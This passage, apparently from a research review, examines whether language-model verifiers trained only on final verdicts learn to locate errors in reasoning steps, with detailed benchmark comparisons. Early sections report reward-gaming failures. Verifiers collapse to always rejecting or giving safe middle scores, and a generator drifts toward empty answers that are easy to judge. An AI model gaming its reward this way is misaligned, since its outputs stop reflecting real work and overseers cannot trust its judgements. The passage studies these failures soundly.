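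Class collapse also occurs outside mathematics. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to judge programs written for programming contests, and let it write and run its own tests before deciding. In the training data, 85% of the programs were faulty. When the researchers rewarded only the verdict, the reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The verifier also nearly stopped testing, with its tool calls falling from 4.9 per program to fewer than one.

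Deng and colleagues then made most of the reward depend on evidence. A correct rejection alone earned 0.05, and an input that actually broke the program earned a further 0.75. With this reward, the verifier could break 63% of faulty programs, up from 41%. That gain doesn't support verdict-only training, because the reward also depended on whether the reported failure was real. The failed run used skewed data, so a balanced set of programs might have given a better result.

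A verifier that outputs a score can also collapse by giving every solution a safe middle score, such as 0.5. *V1* (2026) reports that this happened unless the reward excluded such scores. It also warns that a generator trained alongside a verifier may start producing empty answers, because these are easy for the verifier to judge.

### ProcessBench and a letter puzzle

After training, *RL Tango*'s verifier had an average F1 of 43.9 on ProcessBench:

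| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RL Tango* verifier | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no verifier training | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, no verifier training | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The verifier did better than a model ten times its size on the two olympiad subsets, which is impressive for a model trained without step labels. But its 11-point lead over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct doesn't show how much training improved it, because it started from the base version of that model, and *RL Tango* gives no ProcessBench score for the base version. The base version might have scored much lower, perhaps partly because it didn't follow the format.

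The published comparison also leaves out the strongest models of similar size. It presents the verifier as the best of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models but omits the PRM800K model in the last row, which scores 13 points higher. It also omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained on step labels from rollouts and a larger model's judgements. That model scores 73.5, 30 points above the verifier.

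A verifier with an F1 of 43.9 also fails to locate most errors, unless it rejects most sound traces. If it passes 80% of sound traces, it identifies the right step in only about 30% of flawed ones. To identify the right step in half of flawed traces, it would have to pass fewer than 40% of sound ones. In either case, it would be too unreliable to use alone.

ProcessBench measures only the verifier's performance after training, so the developers used a puzzle with known step labels to track its step judgements during training. The generator receives a list of words and must join their last letters, handling one word per step. The generator and verifier each had 1.5 billion parameters. Both first imitated correctly formatted examples for several dozen training steps, then trained on lists of two to ten words.

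The verifier's F1 for steps rose along with its F1 for verdicts. When the developers froze the generator, both scores improved at first and then levelled off. They concluded that the verifier needs the varied solutions of an improving generator. The test solutions also changed as the generator improved, so the two verifiers were tested on somewhat different solutions. This probably had little effect on the comparison, since a frozen verifier's scores shifted only slightly as the generator changed.

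This is clear evidence that step judgements can improve under a verdict-only reward, but errors are unusually easy to locate in this puzzle. The last letter of "lovesick" is k whatever happened in earlier steps, so the verifier can check each step separately without tracing an error back to its source. The answer is also just the list of step results, so a verifier that solves the puzzle again and compares answers letter by letter has checked every step. In Tim's problem, a verifier can't tell where the solution went wrong by comparing the final numbers, 34 and 42.

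### A second set of measurements

In *STRIDE*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier in the same way and tracked how well it located errors in mathematical solutions. GPT-5 judged the verifier's reports at several points in training. The share that located the error correctly rose from 0.08 to 0.68, and the share with a helpful critique rose from 0.12 to 0.75. The researchers concluded that outcome rewards are enough to teach these skills, "analogous to how chain-of-thought reasoning emerges from outcome reward alone".

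The rise from 8% is large but hard to interpret, because picking a random step would locate the error in about 11% to 19% of ProcessBench's flawed traces. A score below chance suggests that the untrained verifier often failed to give a usable report. Some of the gain probably came from learning to follow the format and to reject flawed solutions. The judge can also be wrong. On the much harder solutions in Hard2Verify, GPT-5 found the first wrong step only about 68% of the time.

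Both teams also found that the verifier's feedback helped the generator. In *RL Tango*, the generator's average accuracy on five competition benchmarks was 46.1% with the verifier and 37.0% with ordinary GRPO. This is weaker evidence about localisation, as the experiments by Zhang and colleagues show. Their generator goes back to an earlier step of a failed solution and tries again from there. On the MATH-500 benchmark, it scored:

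| Where the generator restarts | Verifier's comments included? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No restarts | No | 74.6% |
| The step the verifier flagged | No | 74.8% |
| The step the verifier flagged | Yes | 78.5% |
| Every step up to the flagged one | No | 79.1% |
| Every step up to the flagged one | Yes | 84.6% |

Restarting from many steps helped more than restarting from the flagged step with comments. The researchers chose to restart from many steps partly because this still works when the verifier flags a step slightly too late, so a verifier can be useful without naming the exact step. A verifier frozen before any training gave a tiny improvement, to 75.2%. Verifiers frozen later in training gave larger improvements, which shows that their feedback became more useful.

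### Rewarding critiques that lead to a correction

A verifier's reward can take account of what its critique says without any step labels. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, gave the critique to the generator and counted how many of eight revised solutions reached the right answer. The full reward was

R = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) + λ × (share of revisions that succeed),

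where the second part applies only when the verifier rejects a wrong solution, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose λ is 1 and two reports reject Tim's solution. One says that step 3 ignores the word "each", and seven of the eight revisions based on it succeed. The other wrongly places the error in the subtraction in step 5, and only one of eight succeeds. The original verdict-only reward would give both reports the same score, but now the first earns 1.875 and the second 1.125, so training favours the accurate one.

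The team trained two verifiers with 14 billion parameters. Each went through 600 steps with λ = 0, which is verdict-only training, and then 300 steps with λ = 1. The training data contained at most one right and one wrong solution per problem, which guards against class collapse. On ProcessBench, a separate model read each finished critique and picked out the step it blamed:

| Starting model | F1 before training | F1 after all training |
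|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 49.7 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.8 | 77.1 |

The second model learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and it located errors better before verifier training than the first did afterwards. Tang and colleagues say that their verifiers outperform models trained with step labels. Their table gives Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B a score of 56.5, but that score belongs to the PRM800K model. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B actually scores 73.5, which is higher than the score of one of their two verifiers, a model with twice as many parameters.

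The rewards also can't explain all of the 18- and 8-point gains. Before reinforcement learning, both models were trained to imitate about 10,000 critiques from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Tang and colleagues had discarded critiques with wrong verdicts, so the remaining examples contained many successful attempts to find errors. They give no ProcessBench scores for the models after this stage or after the verdict-only stage, so we can't tell how much each stage contributed to localisation.

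Other measurements give some idea. On solutions to AIME 2025 problems, imitation alone raised the first model's verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%. But its critiques were short, and the researchers found that right verdicts often rested on superficial or faulty reasoning. The critiques also hardly helped the generator to correct its solutions:

| Critiques from | Generator's accuracy after one revision |
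|---|---|
| No critique | 14.4% |
| Verifier after imitation | 15.0% |
| The same, after verdict-only training | 18.5% |
| The same, after more verdict-only training | 19.6% |
| The same, after training with the revision reward instead | 21.2% |

Verdict-only training thus made the verifier more useful to the generator than imitation had. The average critique also grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens over all of reinforcement learning, which left more room for checking individual steps. However, the generator revises a solution only when the verifier rejects it, so better verdicts alone would give it more chances to fix wrong solutions and fewer to spoil right ones. The revision reward brought a further gain, which suggests that verdict-only training had not made the critiques as useful as they could be.

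### Critiques between the steps

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a single 1.5-billion-parameter model as both generator and verifier. It writes a step, criticises it and scores it 1 or 0, then writes the next step. The critique reward depends only on whether the last score correctly marks the final answer as right or wrong. This reward trains the text of every critique, while a separate reward trains the reasoning steps. Because the model criticises step 3 before writing step 4, it can't use the solution's final answer to decide whether step 3 is wrong.

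This model had also seen step judgements before reinforcement learning. It imitated 5,056 solutions in which GPT-5 had written a critique and a score for every step. The experiment therefore can't show that localisation arises without step labels, but it can show what the critique reward adds. The researchers trained two versions from the same starting point, one with the critique reward and one without, and compared their scores with labels from GPT-5-mini. These are averages over five maths benchmarks:

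| Version | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 94.3% | 31.1% | 45.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without the critique reward | 93.9% | 31.6% | 46.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with the critique reward | 85.1% | 57.3% | 67.4 |

With the critique reward, the model flagged almost twice as large a share of the wrong steps and its F1 rose by 21 points, while step judgements barely changed without it. This comparison is the best-controlled evidence so far that rewarding only the verdict can change how a model judges earlier steps.

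Xu and colleagues also point out that the model flagged 23% of steps, close to the 19% that GPT-5-mini labelled wrong. Without the reward, it had flagged only 11%. But a matching total is weak evidence that the model flagged the right steps. If 20 of 100 steps are wrong, a verifier that flags 20 steps at random will find about four of the errors, and one that flags 20 sound steps will find none, though both have the right total.

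The published counts show how many flags were right. Added up over the five benchmarks, they are:

| Version | Steps flagged | Flagged steps that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without the critique reward | 22,907 | 13,016 (57%) |
| With the critique reward | 53,671 | 26,389 (49%) |

With the critique reward, the model found many more errors but also raised many more false alarms. About half of the steps it flagged were sound, a larger share than before. Its flags were still much more accurate than random ones, only about 20% of which would have been right.

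Part of the improvement may simply reflect a stricter standard. A common way to separate strictness from the ability to tell right from wrong is the statistic

d′ = z(share of wrong steps flagged) − z(share of sound steps flagged),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A verifier that only becomes stricter keeps the same d′, provided that its suspicion of sound and wrong steps follows two bell curves of equal width. On the pooled counts, d′ rises from about 1.1 to 1.3. By this measure the model became somewhat better at telling wrong steps from sound ones, and much of the 21-point gain in F1 came from flagging more steps. The comparison is rough, because each version criticised its own solutions and so faced different errors.

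The labels add more uncertainty. On solutions to AIME 2024 problems, GPT-5-mini marked 19.2% of steps as wrong, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 marked 10.1%. The verifier's F1 was about 71 with either set of labels, but F1 doesn't depend on how common errors are. If Claude's labels are right, about 27% of the steps the verifier flagged on these problems were wrong, compared with 48% under GPT-5-mini's labels.

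These scores also count every step separately and don't require the model to find the first error. Xu and colleagues tried to run ProcessBench, but the model was too small to give the position of an error reliably in the required format.

### Large gains from 3,200 traces

The strongest result comes from a method with no imitation stage and no reward for the content of the critique. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) starts with small models that can already reason and follow instructions. The model is prompted to think through a solution, find where the reasoning first becomes invalid, and then label each step and the final answer. The reward is 1 if the final-answer label is right and 0 if it's wrong. Training was a single pass through 3,200 traces for problems from the MATH training set.

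| Starting model | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 |

Unlike the comparison in *RL Tango*, this comparison gives scores for the same models before and after training. The final score of 85.2 is higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's 78.3, although that model is 18 times as large and learned from step labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, which had no special training as a verifier, scores higher at 87.9. The method also improved error localisation in models from the Llama, SmolLM and DeepSeek families.

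The written reasoning seems to matter more than the amount of data. Fan and colleagues trained score-only models on the same 3,200 traces, using two methods described earlier, AutoPSV and implicit rewards. Those models scored 28.6 and 26.7, and even when trained on 197,000 traces they reached only 45.3 and 41.5.

In another test, the researchers told Qwen3-4B-Instruct to output the labels without reasoning. Training raised its F1 by only 0.7 points from 47.5, compared with a gain of 13.9 points for the version that reasoned. One reason is that its responses hardly varied, so GRPO had little to reinforce. The test therefore shows that reasoning makes this training work, but not whether reasoning helps by improving the checks or by making the attempts more varied.

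Asking for separate labels for the steps and the final answer also lets the verifier mark a step as wrong and still predict that the final answer is right. When a wrong step leads to the right answer, a verifier that gives only a single verdict loses the reward if it reports the error.

The Omni-MATH results suggest that the verifier finds errors that comparing final answers would miss. The better of the two models has an F1 of 80.0 on that subset. To reach that score, it must locate the error in at least two thirds of the 759 flawed traces (506), even if it passes every sound trace. Only 500 of the flawed traces have a wrong final answer, so at least six of the errors it locates are in traces that end in the right answer. If it passes 90% of sound traces, it must locate about 546 errors, including at least 46 in traces that end in the right answer.

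Some of the gain may still come from using an existing skill better. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 52.1 on the grade-school problems and 70.1 on the harder MATH problems. A model that can check competition solutions should be able to check grade-school arithmetic, so its low score probably came from something else, such as judging too strictly or trouble with the output format. After training, it scored 89.5 on the grade-school problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct started with a much smaller gap between the two subsets (64.8 and 68.7), so its 14-point gain may be a better estimate of what verdict-only training adds.

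Better verdicts also account for some of the improvement. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's verdict accuracy rose by 17.6 points, more than its localisation F1 did. F1 alone doesn't show how often the model named the right step in the traces it rejected. But the final scores are too high for the reported errors to be mostly invented. An average F1 of 85.2 means the better model located at least 74% of the errors exactly.

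Human annotators examined the reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote on 60 ProcessBench traces after training. The model located the first error correctly in 47 of them, and in 38 of those (63% of all 60) its explanation was also right.

### What the information bound proves

Fan and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Let D be the outcome label, Y the set of true step labels, and Z the reasoning that the verifier writes. R is the model's internal state after it has read the trace and before it starts to reason. They prove that

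I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information about the step labels that the reasoning adds to R. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the reasoning starts, and H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty corresponding to the verifier's error rate P_e. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known.

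Suppose half of the traces are right and the model can't predict which before it reasons. The first term is then 1 bit. If the verifier's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the last term is zero. So the reasoning must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the step labels.

The information about the steps that the theorem requires doesn't have to include where the error is. The outcome label already gives information about the steps, because it shows whether any of them is wrong. Reasoning that consisted only of the word "correct" or "incorrect" would therefore satisfy the bound if it was right 90% of the time. Naming the faulty step in a five-step trace takes up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 more bits, which the theorem doesn't require.

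The bound is more useful as a guide to when the method may fail. If the model can predict the outcome before it reasons, the first term is small and the reasoning can be uninformative. If the outcome depends only loosely on the steps, the last term is large and good verdicts may require little information about the steps.

### Better verdicts, worse localisation

A verifier's verdicts can improve while its ability to locate errors declines. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdict accuracy improved rapidly, but its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell. When they gave the same training to a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, both scores rose and then stabilised.

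The researchers suspect that the weaker reasoner learned a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong, while its step judgements remained incomplete or poorly supported. They recommend starting from models that already reason well step by step. They also suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses begin to get shorter. This rule needs no step labels and reduced the damage in their experiments.

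The verifier in *RL Tango* started from the base version of the same 7-billion-parameter model, so its localisation may also have peaked before training ended. This cannot be ruled out because only its final ProcessBench score is public. But Zhang and colleagues used the same base model in *STRIDE* and saw localisation improve throughout training. Their verifier judged new solutions from a changing generator, which may have reduced the reward from a fixed shortcut.

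Fan and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 1.00 between verdict accuracy and step-level scores for three models. Both scores rose during training, and any two scores that do so will be correlated, so these figures are weaker evidence than they look. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show that good verdicts don't prove good localisation.

Gains were also smaller outside mathematics. On AgentProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first mistake in records of AI agents using tools, three models improved by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points:

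| Starting model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 41.5% | 46.0% |

On the benchmark's question-answering tasks, Qwen3-8B-Thinking fell from 56.8% to 53.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a looser link between steps and outcomes. An agent can take only reasonable steps and still fail because it never looked up a necessary fact. The verdict "failed" is then correct, but there may be no clearly wrong step for the verifier to find.

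## Whether learning to solve problems teaches error localisation

The verifiers in the previous section were rewarded for judging solutions. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, argue that a model can learn to locate errors without any such reward, just by learning to solve problems. In a control experiment by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, however, a small model became much better at solving problems but no better at finding mistakes.

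If learning to solve problems is enough to teach error localisation, any good reasoning model is already a verifier. The results so far for verdict-only training may then partly reflect a skill that other training would have produced anyway.

### Strong solvers on ProcessBench

Feng and colleagues prompted several models to find the first error in ProcessBench traces and compared them with PRMs:

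| Model | Relevant training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning on problems | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning on problems, plus imitation | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step labels | 78.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | General instruction-following | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Specialist training in mathematics | 19.9 |

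QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-R1 both beat the best PRM in the comparison, although neither was specifically trained as a verifier. Size may have helped DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but QwQ-32B is less than half the size of the PRM it beat.

A more serious problem is that the PRM outputs scores directly, while the two reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. Doing so is a large advantage in itself, and it improved Qwen3-4B-Instruct by 16 points in the experiments by Fan and colleagues, even before verifier training.

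It is also unclear how much of the skill comes from reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had no reinforcement learning of its own, yet it scored 27 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family. A model can apparently learn much of the ability to find errors by imitating long solutions, although these solutions came from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

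The last row shows that good solvers can be poor at locating errors. Alibaba built Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems, and its training included reinforcement learning. In every subset, it accepted at least 88% of sound traces but located the error in at most 16% of flawed ones. Its F1 is lower than that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size, which scored 32.6.

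### A training run from a base model

Comparing finished models can't show when they learned to find errors, so Feng and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and rewarded it for correct final answers. They tracked its problem-solving accuracy and its F1 on ProcessBench.

The F1 score and solving accuracy both rose on all four subsets. On GSM8K and MATH, F1 rose sharply in the first 80 training steps, while accuracy improved more gradually. On OlympiadBench, F1 climbed steadily while accuracy fluctuated. The researchers conclude that the model learned to recognise valid reasoning before it had mastered solving the problems.

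A simpler possible explanation for the early rise is that the model learns to give readable answers. A base model may not end its check with a step number that a program can read. Suppose it gives a readable answer for 40% of both flawed and sound traces, and those answers are right for 50% of the flawed traces and 80% of the sound ones. Its accuracies are then 20% and 32%, for an F1 of 25. If it learns to always give a readable answer, its F1 rises to 62, even though it is no better at finding errors.

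Models learn formats quickly. In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward for correct formatting levelled off early in training, while the reward for right answers kept rising. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), control runs that rewarded only the format sometimes matched or slightly outperformed the paper's own method for improving reasoning.

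Feng and colleagues did not include a format-only run, and their curves don't separate unreadable answers from wrong ones. Formatting less convincingly explains the steady later gains on OlympiadBench, because a model should learn a simple format long before the end of training. The run is reasonable evidence that localisation improved, but the sharp initial rise probably exaggerates how much it improved.

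### Solving a problem and judging its solution

Feng and colleagues also checked whether models judge traces better on problems they can solve. They sorted the 3,400 ProcessBench traces by whether the model solved the problem and whether it judged the trace correctly. Their counts give these percentages:

| Model | Correct judgements on problems it solved | Correct judgements on problems it failed |
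|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73% | 31% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78% | 61% |
| QwQ-32B | 83% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 69% |

A chi-square test estimates how often gaps this large would appear by chance if solving and judging were unrelated. The gap was statistically significant for every model when all the traces were combined, and in 14 of the 16 tests on single subsets.

But the test doesn't show that solving helps with judging, because hard problems may make both tasks harder. Suppose half the problems are easy, and a model solves 90% of them and judges 90% of their traces correctly. On the hard half, it solves 30% and judges 60% correctly. Even if solving and judging are unrelated within each half, the model will judge 83% of traces correctly on problems it solved and 64% on problems it failed, a larger gap than DeepSeek-R1's.

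*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers recognise correct responses more reliably on easier problems, and that better solvers are generally better verifiers. *AdvancedMathBench* also reports a correlation between proving and verifying. Both correlations come from comparing models, which can differ in many other ways, so they don't show that learning to solve problems improves verification.

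The right-hand column is more informative. DeepSeek-R1 judged 69% of traces correctly on problems it had failed to solve, so it doesn't always need the right answer to check a trace. Qwen2.5-32B, which had no comparable training in reasoning, judged only 31% correctly.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues gave each model its own solution as a reference while it judged the trace. This raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's F1 from 45.1 to 63.9 but lowered QwQ-32B's from 83.7 to 83.0 and DeepSeek-R1's from 83.5 to 81.1. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had already taught the latter two models to assess reasoning. Alternatively, these models may solve the problem again while they check a trace, so a second copy of their solution would add nothing.

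When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved the problems again, its F1 rose by 23 points on the grade-school problems but by less than 2 on Omni-MATH, where its own solution was more often wrong. Solving a problem again therefore seems to help with localisation mainly when the problem is easy enough for the model to solve.

### Judging their own answers

Despite their high ProcessBench scores, the models did not reliably judge their own solutions to the hardest problems. In a method called Self-PRM, a model writes up to 64 solutions to a problem, judges them and selects the best. With 64 solutions per problem, QwQ-32B scored 90.0% on the 2024 AIME using Self-PRM and 86.7% using a majority vote, a difference of one problem out of 30. Selecting solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B did no better than the majority vote.

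Feng and colleagues then looked at individual competition problems that the models rarely solved. They report that fewer than 10% of the solutions accepted by Self-PRM on difficult problems were correct. Added up over the problems they list, the counts are:

| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions written | 768 | 896 |
| Correct solutions | 18 (2.3%) | 107 (11.9%) |
| Solutions accepted | 174 | 202 |
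| Accepted solutions that were correct | 6 (3.4%) | 37 (18.3%) |

The figure of under 10% fits QwQ-32B but not DeepSeek-R1's total. It is also low partly because so few solutions were correct. If a verifier accepted 90% of correct solutions and rejected 90% of wrong ones, only 18% of the QwQ-32B solutions it accepted would be correct.

QwQ-32B did much worse. It accepted 33% of its correct solutions and 22% of its wrong ones, so its approval was only weak evidence that a solution was correct. DeepSeek-R1's rates were similar, at 35% and 21%.

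These results are compatible with F1 scores above 80 on ProcessBench, because the two tests use different traces. The ProcessBench traces came from older and mostly weaker models, and *Variation in Verification* found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. Models may also have trouble detecting their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each answer. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

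Agents that work in a computer terminal have a similar weakness. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents nearly always checked their work. About 93% of the errors they reported were real, but they missed nearly four in ten wrong results.

In the preprint of their paper, Feng and colleagues conclude that PRMs may not be essential for better reasoning. But in the abstract published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they call for combining process supervision with more reinforcement learning. The results on hard problems fit the second conclusion better.

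### Step labels from Lean

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether training on proofs with step labels produces better verifiers. They got the labels from Lean, the program that checks formal proofs, by a method they call LeanPRM:

1. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, reads a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step has a sentence in ordinary English and a matching line of Lean code.
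2. Lean checks the code. The model never sees the result, so it can't repair its mistakes.
3. If every line passes, all the steps count as correct. Otherwise, the first step that fails and every step after it count as incorrect.
4. A second model call checks whether the failure is mathematical or just a problem with the code. It may make one attempt to fix the code without changing the mathematics.

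The final collection has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps. The researchers set aside 200 of the proofs, half of them flawed, as a test called LeanPRM-Bench. A verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly.

One flawed proof in the collection concerns a number k of at least 2. The theorem states that for any bound N, some number n above N divides the sum of the kth powers of its divisors. In simplified form, the proof goes:

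| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix a bound N. | Correct |
| 2. Try n = 1, whose only divisor is 1. | Correct |
| 3. It remains to show that 1 is greater than N and that 1 divides the sum. | Correct |
| 4. 1 is greater than N. | Incorrect |
| 5. The sum is 1, and 1 divides 1. | Incorrect |

Step 4 is the first incorrect step. Proposing n = 1 in step 2 was a poor choice but not a false statement. Step 5 is true but counts as incorrect because it follows an error.

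The verifier reads only the English sentences. It writes out its reasoning, labels every step and gives a verdict. Its reward is

r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0).

For a flawed proof, R_step is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a sound proof, R_step is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise. A response receives no reward if it is badly formatted or if its verdict contradicts its step labels.

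Here is what different responses to the example would earn:

| Steps the verifier flags | R_step | Reward | Verdict-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 only | 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 | 0.53 | 1 |
| None | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Better solving without better checking

The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model that already reasons at length before it answers. Each copy received 500 GRPO updates with the same settings:

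- The Lean copy learned from LeanPRM's step labels.
- The PRM800K copy learned from human step labels, with the same reward.
- The solver copy practised on 19,200 problems and earned reward only for right final answers.

The solver copy tests whether reinforcement learning on mathematics is enough by itself. Its accuracy on separate problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, so it clearly learned something. The table compares all three with the original model and with four commercial models that had no verifier training in the study:

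| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Solver copy | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| PRM800K copy | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Lean copy | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
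| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |

The solver copy scored about the same on LeanPRM-Bench and worse on all four external tests. However, only three of the five scores measure localisation, because the researchers scored only the verdict on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, a set of olympiad proofs graded by people.

Some of the falls are also only about one point, and another training run might not reproduce them. The researchers tested each model three times but report only one 500-update training run for the solver. The 3-point fall on ProcessBench is harder to attribute to variation between runs. Even without that fall, error localisation did not improve, although solving improved by 17.5 points.

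Formatting complicates this experiment too. The original model scored 37.1 on Hard2Verify, where tossing a coin for each verdict would score 50. It probably often failed to give a readable answer, which counts as wrong. Training rewarded the PRM800K and Lean copies only if they used the required format, so their gains may partly reflect better formatting. The solver copy's training did not reward that format, so its scores may hide some improvement in checking.

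The solver's mathematical skill may also have improved less than its score, which rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. Training limited responses to 6,656 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the limit. If so, the experiment is a weaker test of whether mathematical skill transfers to checking.

Training on step labels worked better, and each copy beat the other on the test most like its own training data. On ProcessBench, whose solutions resemble those in PRM800K, the copy trained on PRM800K gained 8.7 points and the copy trained on Lean's labels gained only 0.6. On LeanPRM-Bench, the Lean copy gained 26.5 points and the PRM800K copy 12.1. The Lean copy also did better on the other three tests. The two sets of labels use different standards for unexplained steps, and the training data differ in style, so the comparison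 doesn't show that Lean's labels are better than human ones.

The Lean copy beat Claude Sonnet 5 on LeanPRM-Bench, probably largely because it had learned that benchmark's rules, since it was well behind all four commercial models on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench. A longer training run, partly on earlier versions of the data, raised its LeanPRM-Bench score to 78.7, but its ProcessBench score was only 72.6.

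Larger models did not gain much more. After training on LeanPRM, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.0 on LeanPRM-Bench, almost the same as the 4-billion-parameter one. A 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 22.7 to 54.0, but it had rarely produced well-formed labels on three of the external tests before training.

The benefit for choosing proofs was also modest. The Lean copy picked a correct proof from 16 attempts at an olympiad problem 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice and 33.2% for the PRM800K copy.

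### Whether the two studies conflict

The two experiments started from very different models. Feng and colleagues used a base model, which had to learn to reason at length and give a clear answer. The other experiment used Qwen3-4B, which could already do both. Alibaba had trained it to imitate the reasoning of larger models, and it scored 74.3 on ProcessBench before the experiment. Learning to solve problems may teach error localisation early in training and then stop helping.

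Qwen3-4B still had room to improve at checking when more practice at solving problems stopped helping. Training on PRM800K raised the same model to 83.0. Fan and colleagues raised a related model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from 60.3 to 85.2 by rewarding only its verdicts.

Another experiment started from an intermediate point. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three models that could follow instructions but had no special training in long reasoning. One copy of each learned to solve problems, and another learned to judge its own solutions. The researchers then measured how accurately they judged solutions from a different model:

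| Starting model | Before training | After learning to solve | After learning to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems improved the largest model's verdicts almost as much as learning to judge did, but it had no effect on the smallest model's verdicts and made the middle one's worse. These results don't show whether localisation changed. In a separate test that came closer to measuring localisation, the researchers inserted mistakes into partial solutions and asked versions of the 7-billion-parameter model to continue them. The copy that had learned to solve recovered only slightly more often than the original, while the copy that had learned to judge recovered much more often.

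Chen and colleagues found that learning to check solutions can improve problem solving more reliably than the reverse. The 7-billion-parameter model that learned only to judge averaged 38.4% on six sets of problems, compared with 38.9% for the copy that learned to solve them, and it used about a quarter as many tokens.

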